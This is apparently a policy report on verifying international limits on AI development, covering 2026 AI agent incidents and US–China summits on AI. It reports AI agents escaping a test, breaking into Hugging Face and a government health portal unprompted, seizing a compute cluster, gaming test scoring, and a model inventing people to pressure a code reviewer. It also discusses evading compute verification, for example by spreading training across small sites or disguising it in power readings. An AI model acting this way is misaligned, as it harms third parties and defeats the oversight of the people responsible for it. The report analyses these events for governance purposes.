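| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers on a small building | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those on a hotel | 12 |
| 100 | 0.1 | A 12-metre container | 117 |
| 16 | under 0.02 | Almost nothing | 731 |

The biggest sites could finish a forbidden run in hours, so inspectors would have to know about them beforehand, and usually could. A site with 100 chips would be very hard to detect, but the run would take four months, and someone might reveal it in that time. Sites between these sizes are harder to police. One with 1,000 chips could finish in twelve days in a building that looks like any other. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a government were deliberately hiding a site, nobody could rule out one with 10,000 chips or more.

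A higher limit would be easier to police. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that limit. But a higher limit would also let everyone build more dangerous models.

### What they can't see

Any limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, thinks it may now be falling at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, a developer in three years could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁷ today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A small team could make a discovery like that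 on ordinary computers without being detected by satellite.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from searching for secret projects to monitoring high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes these checks more feasible, but millions of other people have some training in AI.

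A cheat could also spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes someone who collects thousands of chips in groups too small to report and denies wrongdoing if inspectors find one group. Splitting 10,000 chips into groups of 16 would take 625 sites. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one. But the draft allows people to own 16 chips, so inspectors would also have to prove that the group they found was working with the others.

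Military use is probably the hardest thing to check. An inspector who confirmed that a model stayed within a training limit would not learn whether an army was using it to choose targets, and few armies will let a rival examine their drones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is fairly hopeful about checking data centres but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

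### The MIRI draft

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose starts with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that decides only by consensus. Other countries could join the wider coalition, and a technical body would do the daily work. Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to countries that stayed out.

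The draft would make training above 10²⁴ operations illegal everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could go on using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. These limits were strict even in 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times the maximum. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either would undermine the limits.

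Anybody with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, then would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared building, and would count broken chips as working until somebody certified their destruction.

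A developer planning a training run that needed approval would have to show inspectors all its code and training data, though inspectors could not take storage devices away. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work that the chips' owner had declared. Military sites could give inspectors less access and use more automatic monitoring instead. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

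A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. This is the worst weakness in the draft, and it resembles the Soviet veto over complaints about germ weapons. The other side would still learn something from a refusal, and each government could use its own intelligence agencies and act on what they found.

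A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was rushing to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, and the other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. This resembles the mutual threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but with formal rules. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept an air strike on its own territory because of a promise it once signed.

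Leaving the agreement would take a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its chips. A country that wanted to leave in order to race would have strong reason not to comply, so the commitment problem would remain.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaks and create powers that governments could abuse, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, but IFP reports that Anthropic's newer models clearly outperform people at speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time. An agreement made now would also have to check what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder.

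### How late is too late?

Suppose a secret project would put a country m months ahead if nobody ever noticed it, and that each month of cheating adds one month to the lead. Its rival has a chance q of noticing, and if it does, it notices after d months. If d is as large as m, the project has finished and discovery comes too late. If d is smaller, the rival can stop the project when the cheat is d months ahead and impose a penalty that sets it back c months, perhaps by switching off its registered chips. On average, cheating is then worth

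(1 − q)m + q(d − c),

which is below zero only if c > d + m(1 − q)/q.

A secret project might give a country a 12-month lead if its rival never noticed, but only a four-month lead if the rival caught it after four months. If the rival is certain to notice, any penalty that sets the cheat back more than four months makes cheating a net loss. If the chance of noticing is 80 percent, the penalty must exceed seven months for cheating to be a loss on average, and at 50 percent it must exceed 16. Raising the chance from 50 to 80 percent therefore cuts the required penalty by nine months, while noticing two months sooner cuts it by only two. On these assumptions, several independent ways of catching a cheat are more useful than one very fast way.

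Fast detection matters more if AI accelerates research. If the secret project advanced three times as fast, it would gain its 12-month lead in four months and finish just as the rival noticed. The rival also can't take back a finished model if the cheat has made copies. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada argues that a system that detects cheating only at that point provides "information, not a warning" (Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*). He wants monitoring during the run, quick inspections, and consequences that both sides have agreed in advance.

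The honest side should also be able to restart its own work quickly. If it can catch up within a few months, the other side gains less by cheating, even if the cheating goes unpunished. A government that dismantled its laboratories because it trusted a treaty would lose that protection.

### Inspection and spying

American inspectors at Votkinsk could stand outside the factory gates because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed. Nothing visible leaves a data centre when a model is finished, so inspectors have to look more closely. Daley notes that in doing so they might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do secret work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

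He thinks this can become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse by letting analysts extract more secrets from the same harmless-looking records, including those collected years before.

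Several proposals would let a rival confirm a fact without seeing the secrets behind it. In Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, a developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. It gives inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but would change if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random. A computer that both governments guard repeats the training in those intervals and reports only whether the results match. It wouldn't need to repeat much of the training. If one interval in 20 were false and inspectors checked 60, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false interval.

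That would show that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power meters could help, and they need less access. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used power use alone to identify the kind of work a single Nvidia H200 chip was doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise went undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to get the same result.

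Meters are much worse at measuring how much work the chips have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, the power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell as low as 6 percent. Meters are therefore useful mainly when inspectors can also repeat the work.

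Secure chips could go further and certify facts about a job without revealing the model or its data. Some Nvidia chips already have a basic version of this feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that it needs more research before governments could rely on it. Another proposal is to have an AI system read everything, report only whether the owner has broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. IFP warns that the owner might trick the system with specially prepared files.

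### What is ready and what needs work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check large-scale AI work, any of which could catch a cheat that the others missed. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available now, but they depend on people. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme only after a defector told them. The other three are security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three until researchers develop them much further.

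*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates one of the simpler measures, joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as highly feasible within two years, because arms inspectors have done something similar at missile plants. Chips that could resist tampering by a capable state would take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years, and had seen no significant progress since. According to the Oxford report, data centres could also be ready for verification within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

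They haven't made one so far. IFP's optimistic count is that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. It wants the US government's AI testing centre and the industry to set up a consortium that would give researchers chips to experiment on. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, which is a small sum for this industry.

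IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would be a much better test than relying on inventors' claims about their own devices, though a real intelligence service would try harder than any contestant. A complete data centre built for verification would follow. IFP also wants Washington to use its official talks with China to discuss which methods each side might accept. That matters because Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that Americans designed alone.

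### Do leaky chip controls prove that it can't work?

The record of the American chip controls seems to support Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. According to IFP, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have only about ten times as much available to use.

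But smuggling is only one of the four reasons IFP gives for that gap. The US government has also approved some sales of powerful chips to China, chosen not to enforce rules that should stop factories such as TSMC's from supplying possible Chinese front companies, and let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train Kimi K3, which the White House called the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. The US government knew about these routes and left them open, so they are poor evidence that nobody can keep track of chips.

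An agreement would also work differently from export controls, which try to keep chips out of China even though its government wants them. Under an agreement, both governments would have to register their chips, and each would have a reason to look for private hoards at home. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP supports, would make chips report their location, which would help enforce either policy.

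Smuggled chips are still a problem for an agreement, because China could most easily leave them off the register. A million H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt of electricity, which nobody could hide. But a site with 10,000 would need only about 1 percent as much, and a government that tried to hide it might succeed.

So some verification is possible, at least for big training runs. It is much closer to impossible for research by small teams and for military use. It would be naive to give up something valuable for a promise in either of those areas, however sincere it seemed.

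Daley explores a more modest bargain, in which each government would declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop or accept a cap. Each would get warning of surprises, and failing to detect one run would do less harm because neither would have given up its own work. But the bargain appeals only to governments that expect the competition to continue. A country that thought a few months' lead would settle it for good would not want its rival to have any warning.

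## June to September 2026: AI accidents and whether a disaster would unite rivals

Verification would tell a government what its rival is doing with AI, but in the summer of 2026 several American companies found out only after the fact what their own AI had been doing. The accidents involved agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can use other software or start more agents.

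### What the agents did

The most serious accident began in July as a test, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set about 1,200 agents to find weaknesses in software with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but they improvised a message board and began to call themselves a swarm. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human had told them to do so, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, according to a column in Common Dreams (2026). About 700 agents joined the attack, and some ran experiments that helped the group but harmed their own chances in the test (La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*). IFP reports that agents also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

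In June another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* counts escapes by agents from Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI, and attributes them to badly designed tests. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) recounts in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)* that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a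 human reviewer into approving it.

If careless testing caused these accidents, companies can fix it fairly easily. It would be much worse if training had taught the agents to pursue a good score by any means available. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with the safety group Redwood Research and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months (The Decoder). One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

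### Warnings from the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for international coordination in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an organisation that could slow the most advanced AI work when necessary.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta (Fortune (2026)), and the number soon passed 1,300. The signatories thought AI might soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the American government to support an international effort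 to build the technical and political tools for it, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a "giant collective action problem" in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 467*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' own account sounds more like a trust game, which is less harsh. If it is a trust game, inspectors might be enough to reassure the companies. The letter doesn't show which game it is, because signing required little and a company that hoped to overtake its paused competitors would sign too.

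IFP points out that the letter offers no evidence for its main claims. IFP does find reasonable support for the first claim, that companies are close to automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. Nobody knows how much faster AI would then improve. IFP also thinks "pacing" is too vague, and suggests that governments agree in advance on which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. Companies that reached that point would move people and computing power to safety work or useful products.

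Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He conceded that the attack was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little damage (Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). But he thought a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet, possibly within six to twelve months. In 2023 he had doubted that a slowdown would help, since models were then too weak for anyone to study deception or loss of control in them. He now thought an extra year or two would be very valuable.

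Amodei proposed three steps, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, which Anthropic promised to do whatever the others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible, though Amodei warned that compliance would be hard to verify. This was a real change from January, when he had been sceptical of most cooperation with China, though he still left China to the last step.

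Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning to slow*). Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse but leave the race between laboratories unchanged. It might also alarm Beijing, which would know less about what American models could do.

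The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of good faith than Musk's three words, because admitting them risks exposing trade secrets and would get in the way of a secret sprint. But evaluators would mostly reassure other American companies, since the Chinese government has little reason to trust people American companies let in.

### Trump and Vance refuse

On 13 September, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump about slowing down AI. He said America was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen. The next day he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America had one (Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*). Vice-President Vance called companies' pleas for regulation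 a Trojan horse. Later that month, Trump rejected international cooperation on AI in his speech to the United Nations.

Vance's suspicion has some basis. Large companies can afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of wanting such rules. That is a good reason to look closely at the rules a company proposes, but it has no bearing on whether agents broke into Hugging Face.

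Trump's argument about China is stronger if American companies would be slowing down alone. But the third step in Amodei's plan was an attempt to include China, and Trump rejected it without finding out what Beijing would do. China's *Global Times* was just as hostile for the opposite reason, calling the essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both complaints can be partly right, since the terms of a slowdown would decide whom it favoured. In answer to Trump, Altman said the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

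Some Americans were more worried than their president. In a poll dated 9 September, 64 percent said advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The day before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes that the pollster is aligned with the Democrats and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions. He is more worried about people using AI to hurt one another, which is also easier for rival governments to agree about.

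### Does cooperation need a catastrophe?

Four researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, had predicted much of this deadlock in March. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI will probably require a significant disruption, because Washington and Beijing each want national advantage and the companies know far more than the officials who might regulate them. A crisis can make doing nothing worse than cooperating and weaken the people who would normally block an agreement. They don't want a crisis, and call preparing for one a second-best approach.

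Garton Ash thinks even this is too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 percent, but doubts that an "AI Hiroshima" would bring people together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force a quarter of a century after Hiroshima, even though only a few governments controlled the bomb. AI is more like ten Manhattan Projects run by competing companies, he writes, and the first disaster will not hit every country equally. He also sees no obvious equivalent of mutually assured destruction to restrain Washington and Beijing.

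The nuclear record supports Garton Ash on Hiroshima, since the Baruch Plan failed and an arms race followed. But the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people, did far more for cooperation. It made both leaders fear the same nuclear war, whereas Hiroshima had shown the Soviets what the Americans could do to them. A near miss can therefore be enough, and some agreements didn't need one, as when Nunn and Lugar began securing Soviet warheads before anybody had stolen any.

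Waiting for a disaster would be a bad plan even if disasters reliably united rivals, because an AI system that had escaped control might leave no one able to negotiate. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to set up an international AI agency now. Wilkinson and colleagues want the treaties at least drafted in advance. The United States had fully drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, covering another group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to accept it in 2016. Having the draft let governments act quickly once they were ready.

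### What makes a disaster unite or divide

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when they have an undeniable cause, hurt all the major powers equally, and occur in fields with trusted experts and existing institutions. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all these conditions. Banks failed in every large economy at once, officials understood how the panic spread, and central banks could act immediately. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks.

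The WannaCry attack of May 2017 did much less. It locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences, but few international rules followed. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of any institution with authority over such attacks. A simpler reason is probably that Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, so each country could protect itself without help from others.

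That suggests another condition, that the remedy should require little sacrifice but depend on the other side's cooperation. Chernobyl is the best example. The Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Within five months countries had agreed, through the IAEA, to warn one another of nuclear accidents and to help when one happened. Every country needed its neighbours' warnings, and could get them without giving up a reactor.

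| Disaster | Did rivals agree on the source? | Who suffered? | Main remedy | Did it need rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Mostly the Soviet Union, also its neighbours | Early warning of accidents | Yes, cheaply |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Broadly | All large economies | Common rules for banks | Yes, at some cost |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Largely | Computers in 100 countries | Installing an existing repair | No |
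| COVID-19, from 2019 | No | Everyone, very unequally | Early data, vaccines | Yes, but each wanted vaccines first |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | An American company | Safer testing | No |

A disaster can also make rivals trust each other less while making them more afraid. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a shared danger of size D, restraint made sense when a government's confidence in its rival was at least 2/(1 + D). Suppose a disaster raises both governments' estimate of D from 1 to 3. The confidence needed for restraint then falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, so two governments that were 60 percent sure of each other would now hold back. But if the quarrel over blame cuts their confidence to 40 percent, both keep racing even though they fear the danger more.

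A disaster that sets back one side can have the same effect. If an accident forced American companies to stop for six months, China would gain six months on them, and Washington would be afraid to let the pause continue.

### If the next accident reaches China

The 2026 accidents began in American companies, which helped because nobody could accuse China of causing them and OpenAI published a good deal about its own failure. But they gave Beijing no urgent reason to negotiate, since the victims the companies named were mostly American or allied, and the obvious remedy was for American companies to test more safely. A treaty on the pace of research would need China's participation but would require far greater sacrifices from both countries than safer testing. Little public information exists about accidents in Chinese laboratories.

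The result might have been very different if the agents had broken into a Chinese bank or power company. Chinese officials would have seen an American program attacking their systems, and they would have had little reason to believe an American denial, because Washington would deny a deliberate attack too.

Suppose the Chinese officials thought there was a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. An innocent American government might open the company's records only half the time, because they contain valuable secrets, while a guilty one would do so perhaps one time in twenty. If Washington opened the records, the officials' suspicion would fall to about 2 percent. If it refused, their suspicion would rise to about 32 percent, even though an innocent government would refuse half the time.

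It would therefore help if the two sides agreed beforehand on what to show each other after an accident. The Indian Express column describes this kind of crisis communication as the most feasible form of cooperation, and the US government proposed an incident channel before the September summit. Governments could use such a channel to share only what companies have told them, and the Australian government waited about three months to hear about the incident involving its own health portal.

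## May to December 2026: three summits between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI accidents, which the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) described as the first public framework of its kind between the two countries. Their other understandings about AI are harder to confirm, because some appear in only one government's account.

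### Beijing and Washington

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the Beijing summit, lists achievements including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion a year of farm exports. AI isn't among them, although the two governments were then moving towards new official talks on it. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the meeting had at least brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for discussion. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the summit's "constructive strategic stability" less favourably, as Beijing's attempt to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

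By September AI was at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's visit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). The AI talks took place during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

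The White House described the Washington summit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main sentences on AI. According to the White House, the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term, but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence".

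In War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan quotes the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, in which the two countries would continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep AI under human control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments announced the incident channel, and China added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI, but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing it, Xinhua's Japanese service reported.

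The new dialogue may already have met, depending on what counts as a meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN treats the New York talks as the first session, chaired by He and Bessent, and reports that the two sides confirmed a second for 27 November. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The American phrase "next exchange" supports UDN's count, though a session held on the sidelines of trade talks is a limited start.

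### Shenzhen, and a promise that only one side reported

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations before the third meeting. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

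Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account also announces an "action plan" for their relationship but gives no details. It doesn't mention the incident channel, model testing or military use of AI.

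Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but he didn't say what they would be. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government put this in a written statement, and Bessent's descriptions of it varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

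These are very different promises. If a commander ordered an attack by a thousand drones and each drone then picked its own target, that would break the broader promise but keep the narrower one, because a human launched the operation. Each government could honestly claim to be complying while the other thought it was cheating, as happened with "heavy" missiles in the 1970s. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Nobody could check compliance anyway, because an army's targeting software is among the hardest things to inspect.

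In November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. So Beijing is willing to endorse statements on military AI, at least in the setting it prefers. Its silence after Shenzhen may mean that Xi agreed to less than Bessent described, or that he didn't want to make a military promise with Washington alone.

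The three-way declaration with Vladimir Putin on the same day dealt with nuclear risks, which gave the presidents another opportunity. They could have extended to Russia the 2024 American–Chinese promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but they didn't, and the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI.

The table below compares the two governments' accounts.

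| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| Incident channel | Written, September | Announced in September, absent from the Shenzhen account |
| AI under human control | Bessent's speech, November | Written, September and November |
| Sharing ways to test models | Bessent's speech, November | Absent from the Shenzhen account |
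| Humans in military decisions | Bessent on television, November | Absent from the Shenzhen account |

### What the two governments did meanwhile

Trump told reporters after the Washington summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said of sharing technology, "I'm not looking to open it up." At a press conference on 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, he said the two countries could work on safeguards and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. That seems accurate, and the United States wanted much the same from the Soviet Union.

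Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times. From Beijing's perspective the timing was insulting, but the rule closed a loophole that American critics had complained about for months. The White House was also under pressure after a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, though Beijing dismisses the accusations as a smear.

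China was holding back too. It was on course to meet its pledge to buy soybeans in 2026, but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised to buy. Its rare-earth exports were far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that his country had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they could still buy, because China wanted to develop its own.

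None of this breaks an AI agreement, because neither government promised to slow down or to share anything. The two countries can run a warning channel during a technology race, as Washington and Moscow did during an arms race. But the chip controls could make the channel work less well, and companies have more reason to avoid honest reports as competition intensifies. A Chinese company that reported an accident might have to reveal that its model ran on chips that were smuggled or rented through a loophole. An American company that reported one would give a competitor clues about what its best models can do.

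### What Chinese officials now say about losing control

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry. Their government's language has since changed considerably. In 2025 a revised official framework on AI safety listed preventing loss of control among its principles. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders a few months later. By autumn 2026, Chinese accounts of meetings with Trump routinely included a line on human control of AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted.

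In November 2026, an essay on governing AI in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

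An essay in a party journal shows what the leadership is willing to have its officials read, but it is not a policy. It does weaken the old American objection that the Chinese side regards loss of control as science fiction. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would give up to prevent that loss. Lonergan, too, notes that Beijing judges AI's dangers partly by what they mean for the party's own security.

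The cooperation organisation is also ambiguous, since a government might found one out of fear, or because it wanted to write the rules while Washington showed little interest in doing so. China has been offering AI talks to other countries too, and in November it agreed to a dialogue on AI safety and governance with Australia, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Talking to Washington about AI is therefore not much of a concession, and Americans can infer little from it about Chinese intentions.

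Legislation would give them better evidence. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI laws and set safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. If those laws make Chinese companies report accidents, or hold back a profitable model that fails a test for dangerous behaviour, Beijing will be imposing costs on companies it wants to succeed. A law that mainly tightened control of what chatbots can say would be much weaker evidence.

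### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan judges the September agreements by what they would limit. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they have no verification or enforcement. They are therefore confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

She doubts that AI arms control is realistic at present, partly because great powers won't readily limit a technology whose military value they can't yet judge. But the two countries share some fears. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, in the words she quotes. Researchers have also found that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lean towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

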